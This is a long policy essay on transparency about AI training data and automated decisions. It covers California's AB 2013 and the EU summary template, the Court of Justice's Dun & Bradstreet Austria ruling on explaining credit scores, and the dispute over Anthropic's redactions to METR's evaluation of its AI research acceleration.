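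The decision could affect other laws. A supporter of AB 2013, in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warns that a win for xAI on free speech would show companies how to challenge SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Hattingh considers those laws safer because they deal with catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets. The exemption helps against a property claim, but not against a claim that the law compels speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The institute, which defends free speech, has asked the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

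### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size of the datasets as trillions of tokens. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. xAI's summary likewise names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, but an illustrator might not think to look for it in the document where xAI put it, which is called *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

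Anthropic has posted a summary too. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Claude wrote all of it, based on its formatting, and that the companies aren't taking the law seriously. A summary written by Claude could still be accurate, so its authorship matters less than how much it discloses. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a separate description of Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data, which is about as broad as OpenAI's summary.

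An illustrator could learn from OpenAI's or xAI's summary that a drawing on a public website might be in the training data. The date in OpenAI's summary also shows that the company was already collecting data when the illustrator posted the drawing in, say, 2020. Neither summary shows that the company used the drawing. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, points out that rights holders need to know whether a company used their work to prove infringement and to negotiate a licence. To find out, the illustrator would still have to write to the company or sue.

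The summaries are a little more useful to customers. A business that reads OpenAI's summary learns that information from users can go into training, and might check its contract before uploading confidential files. But it would struggle to choose between OpenAI and xAI based on their training data, because both companies describe it in such broad categories.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

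Shen and colleagues identify three common fallacies in data-transparency policy, each of which involves a gap. The specification gap lies between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. The supporters of AB 2013 hoped it would help with bias, privacy and copyright, among other things, but a general description of the data can't do all of this:

| Reader's question | What AB 2013 requires | What would answer the question |
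|---|---|---|
| Does this model's training data include personal information? | A statement that it does or doesn't | The same statement, if it is true |
| Did the company train on my drawing? | Sources, dates and whether any data are under copyright | A yes-or-no answer about the drawing |
| Do the data represent people like my patients? | Sources and types of data | A large random sample, or all the data |
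| Did the model see the test questions in training? | Whether and why the developer processed the data | A yes-or-no answer about each question |
| Did the company pay its data workers fairly? | Nothing | Details of who did the work and their pay |

Even perfect information about the data wouldn't settle whether a model is biased. A developer can give more weight to under-represented groups during training, so unbalanced data may still produce a fair model.

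Another California bill, AB 412, would go further on copyright by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist. The objection is strong against a complete list, since nobody keeps a record of who owns every page on the web. It is weaker against a yes-or-no answer about a particular work, because the rights holder supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it, though edited copies and short quotations would still cause disputes. OpenAI opposes even this, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), and points to its cooperation with copyright holders.

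AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty, so the state will probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, which allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. An author whose book a company used without permission may have lost money through the copying, but the missing disclosure didn't cause that loss.

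A developer that discloses everything might also give evidence to people who want to sue it for copyright infringement, so it could sensibly decide that a vague summary is less risky. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, which may help it find and act against developers that haven't published a summary. Checking whether a published summary is true would be much harder without access to the data.

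The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what people understand or what companies do. OpenAI's and xAI's summaries are too similar to give customers much reason to switch, so the companies have little reason to change their training data. Journalists and researchers may make better use of the summaries, for example by using the collection dates to look for subjects on which a model's information is out of date.

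### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Lawmakers wanted the summary to be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a standard template so that developers would know how long the summary should be.

The template sets different disclosure rules for different sources of data. A large company that collected web pages itself must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. It can describe privately licensed datasets in much more general terms. A newspaper could look for its website on the list, but it wouldn't know which articles the company used. The name of an unusual private archive, which is the secret xAI most plausibly has, would get more protection than the name of a popular website.

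OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows some advantages of using a form. It names the model, gives a version number and date, and states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, whereas OpenAI's California page describes its systems as a group. But the European form also covers all later releases in Astra's "model lifecycle", so customers can't assume that each update will get a new summary.

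Europe has stronger penalties too. Shen and colleagues cite fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission could begin to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, although the company had been serving a version of that model since at least February. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine prompts developers to complete their disclosures, though it may be a coincidence.

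### The ingredients-label argument

Supporters of these laws often compare training data to food ingredients. A biscuit company has to list flour, sugar and palm oil on the packet, but it can keep its recipe secret. On this view, xAI could list its kinds of data and still keep secret how it selects, mixes and filters them. Hattingh adds that people sometimes discover that an ingredient is toxic only after years of use, and a public list then shows which products contain it. Similarly, if someone found that attackers had planted false material in a popular dataset, customers would want to know which models were trained on it.

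The comparison works well for common ingredients, since a rival gains nothing from learning that a biscuit contains sugar or that a developer trained its model on public web pages. It is weaker for rare ones. Choosing an unusual dataset may be the most valuable part of developing a model, and a rival that learns which dataset was used may be able to license it too.

The comparison with food ingredients also fails because nobody can tell from a list of datasets how a model will answer a question, while a person with a peanut allergy knows what peanuts will do. Inspectors can test a biscuit for undeclared peanuts, but testing a model may not reveal that it learned from a particular book, because the model may never repeat a passage from it.

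Food labels are less reliable than the comparison implies. When American regulators tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the regulators later stopped random checks. But those labels gave specific figures that a laboratory could prove wrong. The summaries that OpenAI and xAI posted in California are vaguer, like a label that lists only "plant products" and so doesn't help someone who needs to avoid peanuts.

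## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Someone turned down by a computer needs an explanation of their own case, which a summary of training data can't provide. The company that holds this information may claim that its method is a trade secret. The leading European decision on this conflict is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 27, 2025). The case concerned a credit score, but the same rule would apply to an AI service that rejected loan applications without human involvement.

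### The refusal and the first court cases

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused the applicant, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how it reached that result. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

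D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour, and that D&B should at least have explained properly why it couldn't tell her more. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

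CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what D&B had to disclose to her. The expert said it had to disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

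The Vienna court had good reason to want D&B's information checked, because what the company had sent CK, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, although its actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy. The court asked the Court of Justice how much D&B had to explain, whether CK had to be able to verify the explanation, and how to handle trade secrets.

### What the Court required

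The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It generally also lets them contest the decision, and the Court of Justice reasoned that they cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

D&B therefore had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce her result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company had used. The Court added that a complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

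Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If D&B had sent her a page of coefficients, she might have known more about its scoring than its competitors did, but still not known whether her age, her address or something else had led to the refusal. This makes a compromise easier, because the information a company most wants to hide is often not what the applicant most needs. But the Court did not rule that formulas must always stay secret.

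The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. It did not adopt the expert's list. CK could check her personal data under the general right of access, and could obtain the profile behind the refusal if D&B had never given it to her. D&B also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her. However, the judgment doesn't entitle every applicant to all the material needed to recalculate a score.

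### An explanation without the formula

Suppose a phone operator accepts customers with a score of at least 580, and a scoring company gives an applicant 550. The figures are invented, and a real system would probably use more factors. This one starts everyone at 500 and adds points:

| Factor | Her data | Points, kept private | What she is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-collection cases in the past three years | One | 10 out of 60 | Lowered her score most; without the case, she would have passed |
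| Time at her current address | Eight months | 0 out of 20 | Lowered her score; a full year would have helped, but not enough alone |
| Credit applications in the past six months | Three | 10 out of 25 | Lowered her score; having at most one would have helped, but not enough alone |
| Bills paid on time in the past two years | All | 30 out of 30 | Raised her score |

Without the debt-collection case, she would have scored 600. Living at her address for a year would have given her 570, and making fewer credit applications would have given her 565, but both together would have given her 585. The company should tell her about this combination too, or she may think that only the debt matters.

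If the debt belongs to a previous tenant, she can now ask the scoring company to correct her file and the operator to reconsider. If the debt is hers, she knows she may qualify in a few months, once she has been at her address for a year and her recent credit applications no longer count.

A competitor that saw this explanation would learn the four factors and could work out that the debt-collection case lowered her score by at least 30 points. It wouldn't learn the starting value or the full table of points. The formula isn't perfectly safe, because a competitor could probably estimate the points fairly well, but it would need thousands of applicants to share their explanations.

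The scoring company may not know the cut-off, because the operator sets it. An explanation like this one therefore needs information from both companies.

### Who decides whether the secret stays secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a general denial, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets without requiring any authority to review the redactions.

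The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy. After seeing the material, a court can order full or partial disclosure to the person, but only as much as they need to exercise their rights effectively. Where possible, the court should choose a form of disclosure that doesn't harm others' rights. Trade secrecy can limit what the person receives, but it can't justify withholding everything.

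The Court did not say how much weight a trade secret deserves. In the invented example, an authority could first ask which parts meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Every credit bureau knows that unpaid debts matter, so that factor isn't secret, but the table of points probably is. It could then ask whether the applicant needs the points to contest the refusal. If the ranked factors and the possible changes are enough, the points can stay private. If she doubts the arithmetic, the authority can check it for her.

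This is a much better way to test a claim of secrecy than accepting the company's own label, but it has drawbacks. The applicant has to argue about material she can't see, and the authority needs staff who can understand it. The process is also slow. CK won in the federal court in 2019 and was still trying to enforce that ruling in 2025.

### American credit notices

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it lets them keep their formulas secret. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give the main specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

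Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that refuses someone because of a credit score must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four.

The applicant in the example might receive her score of 550 and a list with "collection action", "length of residence" and "number of recent inquiries". Getting this without a lawsuit would be a big advantage over CK's experience. But the notice wouldn't have to explain how each factor counted against her or what would have changed the result, so she wouldn't learn that the debt-collection case alone had caused the refusal.

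American lenders have sent refused applicants lists of reasons for decades while keeping their formulas secret. This is good evidence that a company can give useful reasons without destroying the value of its scoring system.

### Whether people will game the factors

Companies also argue that people who know the factors will manipulate them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that this danger is real but much narrower than companies suggest. They define gaming as behaviour that gets people favourable decisions they don't deserve. Disclosing a factor creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

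- The factor is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change it.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them more eligible.

Someone who starts paying bills on time because of the explanation isn't gaming the system, since she has become a better customer. She also can't claim an extra year at her address without lying. Delaying a credit application until after she has the phone contract is closer to gaming, because she may need as much credit as before. To deal with this, the company could tell her that fewer applications would have helped but keep the exact number private.

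The article's title refers to a familiar problem in economics, in which someone acting on another's behalf (the agent) serves their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. Such a company may object that disclosure would let people game its system or would reveal trade secrets, because it wants to hide that the system is careless or biased.

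A lender's pattern of errors can help show whether its fear of gaming is sincere. If it already accepts many people who don't repay, it is tolerating the kind of error that gaming produces, so its fear is less convincing. The article concedes that a secret system that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a sufficiently accurate one that they couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build.

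It is also sceptical about long-lasting trade secrets in this field. Competitors can usually buy a product and take it apart, or invent something similar, which limits how long a trade secret lasts. They can't easily do this with a scoring system, because its results are scattered among many people and they lack the data behind it. The company may have collected those data cheaply in its ordinary business, so a long period of secrecy may reward it far beyond what it invested.

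### Disclosure in stages

Cofone and Strandburg favour what they call phased disclosure. A company would first disclose facts that nobody can game or copy, such as its error rates and the share of each social group that it accepts. It would also say where its data came from and what the system is meant to predict. If these facts suggested a problem, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. The most sensitive details could go only to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court.

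For example, the invented scoring company might find that it refuses young people twice as often as everyone else. An authority could then ask whether this is because young people move house more often, and whether time at an address predicts unpaid phone bills. If the company had no good answer, the authority could demand to see how many points it gives for time at an address and the evidence for them.

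Error rates are hard to measure in credit because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid. According to the article, the share of each group refused can still be measured, and a decision-maker who cannot produce error rates has failed a minimum standard. That is a little harsh on lenders, but they could estimate the missing error rates by accepting a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

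Group statistics wouldn't have told CK why the operator refused her, so staged disclosure can't replace an individual explanation. But it would help with a problem she couldn't have discovered alone, such as a system that is unfair to thousands of people like her.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

CK's case shows that a clear explanation can fail to match the decision. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it came with a good score that didn't fit the refusal. By using the word "actually", the Court ruled out explanations that only give a plausible account of how such systems generally work.

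Even an honest company may have to choose among several sets of reasons. The American commentary lets lenders compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists of reasons from the same score. With a complex AI model, the company may use separate software to estimate which factors mattered, and that estimate can be wrong.

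Cofone and Strandburg argue that technical complexity is a weaker excuse than it seems, because companies choose their models and simpler ones often perform almost as well. They add that a general description can't reveal every fault, so auditors need the code, data and technical details to reproduce results. An auditor with that access could compare the stated reasons with the actual calculation.

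An explanation of what would have changed the result is easier to test than a list of reasons. The authority can remove the debt-collection case from the applicant's data and run the calculation again. If she is still refused, the explanation was false. But a true explanation can also mislead. If a different postcode would also have changed the result, a company might mention only the debt, so the authority should look at every factor the system used.

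In April 2025, however, a regional court in Bavaria held that a company has met its duty once it declares that the information it has given is complete, and that suspecting the information is incomplete or inaccurate doesn't give someone a further claim (LG München II, 2025). CK had more than a suspicion, because her good score contradicted the refusal, but most applicants won't have evidence like that.

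### How authorities and courts have applied the ruling

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to concern the individual. It also told companies to send the authority any information they claimed as a trade secret, and said they could be fined for breaking these duties.

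In September it applied this standard to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. A customer had applied for energy through an agent in October 2023, and within a single minute the supplier sent a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and couldn't check each one by hand. KSV1870 argued that its exact method was a trade secret and that it had to tell the customer only the general principle.

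The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) gave both companies four weeks to explain which data and which mathematical and statistical principles had produced the score, how each input had influenced it, and how the score could affect a contract. The explanation had to be clear enough for an average person to understand, but the order did not require the companies to disclose the formula itself.

The customer's complaints had already led the supplier to offer a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then the customer had signed a more expensive one elsewhere. KSV1870 later recalculated the score and found a lower risk. Contesting a score can therefore work, but an explanation that arrives months later may not save the person any money.

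The ruling marks a bigger change in Germany. In 2014 its Federal Court of Justice, applying an older law, put the secrecy of score formulas, weights and comparison groups ahead of transparency (Blasek, 2025). In November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden took a different approach in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant with no record of missed payments a score of 85.96%. A bank treated the score as a sign of high risk and refused the applicant a €5,000 loan in 2018.

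According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the score and explain how changes to the data would alter it, but can keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court was not persuaded by SCHUFA's claim of confidentiality, partly because the company had already announced a new score with twelve published criteria that people could calculate. The court allowed an appeal.

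Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can use the right. In a case about a mail-order company that had looked up a man's score in 2019, a lower court had found only that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of certain ways to pay. On June 11, 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that this possibility wasn't enough and that the right required an actual automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on him.

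On the same day, the court ruled in another case that the general economic statistics used in a score aren't personal data, so people can't demand them under the general right of access. The court left open whether a company might have to disclose them when explaining the logic of a decision, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*.

Someone who is clearly refused, like CK, can still demand an explanation under these rulings. A shopper who is never shown the option to pay by invoice will find this harder, because they may not know that a computer made a decision about them.

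## The redacted evaluation of Anthropic's research speed

In CK's case, a court could inspect the scoring method the company wanted to keep secret, but no court had that role when Anthropic decided how much of an outside evaluation of its research the public could read. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent eleven weeks studying how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of new ones. If models improve much faster than companies and governments expect, both have less time to test the models and prepare for their risks.

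### What METR saw and concluded

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data, but no payment.

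METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. (R&D is research and development.) Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score:

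| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

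METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain. By simple arithmetic, if the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Access to internal data affected the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the speed-up at about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed.

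### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. This power was broader than the one in California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to claim a trade secret or another listed ground when they redact a document. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

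METR used that right to report that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the redacted material: indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what might hold research back, and projections of future models' results. Anthropic received the unredacted report on October 22, two weeks before publication.

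METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, could slow research even if AI wrote all the code. A reader who expects such a shortage can't tell how carefully METR considered it or what figures led it to a different conclusion.

METR marked the redactions well. Its report has a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and METR says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. They are far more useful than the bare label "trade secret" in a route receipt. However, some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. If a note said that Anthropic had removed the results of a new way to train models on synthetic data, a rival would know what to try next.

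Publishing everything might not have settled the question either. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project judged that the rate had about doubled. This uncertainty is also a good reason for more people to see the evidence, because interpreting ambiguous data, unlike checking that two files are identical, benefits from several experts who can disagree.

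### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic had shown METR a private version as well as the public one, and Brinsa compares the two.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

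The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. It is hard to see how a competitor could have used the more informative wording, since a rounded speed-up doesn't reveal how anyone achieved it. The redactions in METR's own report were justified as protecting information that could accelerate rivals, but that justification would be very weak here.

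METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of July 15, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In June, Anthropic had proposed testing whether the public can reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who has seen everything. The August report did badly on that test on the question of the threshold. METR's review partly fixed this without publishing the private version, which is the best evidence in this case that a confidential reader can help the public.

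### Parliament's request

On November 27, the British MP Liam Byrne wrote to Pip White, who leads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. The committee was already holding an inquiry into AI and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other companies in October. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the unredacted METR report, or other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction. He set a deadline of December 4.

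White (2026) replied that day and refused. She gave one reason for all the redactions: they removed commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. She called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied within hours and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

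Byrne is right about the main point, because White's explanation concerns what rival developers might do with the information, and a committee of MPs isn't a rival developer. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians have less practice than METR at handling technical secrets. Those risks would justify precautions, such as letting members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies, or letting the committee appoint a technical adviser bound by a confidentiality agreement. White's letter doesn't discuss any such arrangement.

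The committee might still struggle to judge the evidence, which METR's specialists found ambiguous after eleven weeks. But it could more easily judge whether the redactions were reasonable. For each redaction, a technical adviser could check what a competitor would learn from the withheld text and whether Anthropic could have released a range or a rounded figure instead.

Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions would be more reassuring if the finding were entirely unwelcome to the company. Fast progress worries regulators but also attracts investors, and Faisal reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq that same month. Nothing in the published material suggests that METR exaggerated the speed-up, and METR was open about the low estimates. Still, Anthropic supplied the data and may benefit from the result, so outsiders have good reason to want to check it.

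### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

The terms of METR's agreement were part of a wider dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later, using the phrase "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, quotes people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

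Whether Anthropic kept Amodei's promise in METR's case depends on what counts as a key finding. METR freely published its main conclusions, so in one sense Anthropic kept the promise. But METR wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic had redacted some of the "key findings" that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The assessment had begun in August, before the promise, so the agreement may have used older terms. The episode shows why a promise about "findings" needs to specify whether it includes the evidence.

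The companies worry most about embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company, as METR's did. These staff see a great deal and may later work with a competitor. Reuters reports that two precautions are under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

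Having a company observer accompany the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would both reduce the risk of leaks, but both measures have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator that a safety test was rushed if a manager is in the room. The observer could check which files the evaluators copy without attending their interviews. The ban is reasonable for one person, but it would do more damage if it covered a whole organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, which would be difficult under such a rule.

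Evaluators can take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures limit how much any one person could take to a rival, but that person would still remember what they learned.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has tried to standardise terms like these. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator negotiating alone has little bargaining power because the company can invite someone less demanding, so common terms help.

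The terms for publishing an evaluation need to state precisely who decides that a passage is confidential and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something was removed. METR had a clear right to tell readers, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public, even if METR thought the removal was unnecessary. A stronger agreement would let a neutral expert settle disagreements about individual passages by a deadline, so that a company couldn't delay an awkward report by arguing over it.

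### A trusted reader in place of publication

One reason to rely on a trusted reader is that most people would need experts to explain Anthropic's internal data even if it were published, much as investors depend on analysts to explain company accounts. If a competent and honest evaluator can read everything and report a conclusion, the public gets most of the benefit of publication, and competitors get much less help.

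The arrangement also makes companies more willing to share data with evaluators, because a company that had to publish whatever its evaluator read would have a strong reason to show the evaluator less. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented. It saw figures on several stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report.

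METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives some idea of how well this can go. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also had an unredacted report when it reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it reviewed the redactions made for the public version. In the four-company exercise, METR could tell readers that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report, so readers who trusted METR could also trust that the public text wasn't missing anything decisive.

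The November report offers no such assurance, because most of the best evidence is missing. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Three features of the arrangement affect how much they should trust them.

#### Who chooses the reader

Anthropic chose to give METR access but has refused it to others. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined a second time and that the institute wouldn't get access to OpenAI's new model either. White's letter in December nevertheless described Anthropic's work with the institute as an important collaboration.

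An evaluator that depends on invitations may soften its criticism to get the next one, even if it takes no money. METR's record is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, among other things. In August, Anthropic still invited METR back.

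But that depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and a company with more to hide might have picked someone else. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about evaluators' independence, while both companies are giving them more work. Anthropic has itself proposed that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random, which would remove much of the problem. A subpoena, which Mowshowitz urges Congress to use, would also show the evidence to someone the company hadn't selected.

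#### What the reader may say

If METR had not been allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, it would have had to publish a report that misleadingly appeared complete, or no report at all. The disclosure revealed none of Anthropic's technical secrets and let the public judge how far to rely on the published evidence. Any confidential evaluation should, at a minimum, give the evaluator this right.

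But a company can also leave evidence out of its report without redacting it. METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the February risk report. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that the public couldn't see, and METR didn't review whether leaving them out was appropriate. An evaluator therefore needs the right to comment on any missing evidence, including evidence the company never put in the report.

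METR's right was also much weaker than a court's power to order disclosure, as in CK's case. METR could tell the public that important evidence was missing, but it couldn't release any figure if Anthropic objected.

#### When the secret is the evidence

Companies can withhold many secrets, such as a credit formula or a filter's threshold, and still disclose the facts people need. This is harder when those facts include how fast a company's research is going. A person familiar with past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

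Suppose Anthropic's AI agents had found a way to train a model with half the usual computation. An evaluator would consider this strong evidence that AI was speeding up research. A rival would want to copy the technique, and doing so would spread the acceleration that worried the evaluator. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting is therefore partly about safety, and it is a fairly good reason to withhold details of methods, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

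A less detailed statement could still help in this example. METR might write that AI agents had made one discovery that roughly halved the cost of a training run, without explaining how. Competitors would learn that such a discovery was possible, which has some value to them, but much less than the method. If even this would reveal too much, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence independently and publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would provide a check on METR's interpretation without requiring either evaluator to publish the secret.

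A second opinion wouldn't help if both evaluators relied on misleading data. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. For a study like METR's, evaluators would need to choose some of the records and interviewees themselves, and compare the company's summaries with the raw logs. Readers can't assess how well an evaluator made these checks if the description of them is also redacted.

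### The American government's testing framework

A government agency may have advantages as a confidential reader, since the company doesn't choose it and it may be able to act on what it finds, but it can also keep its own work secret. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

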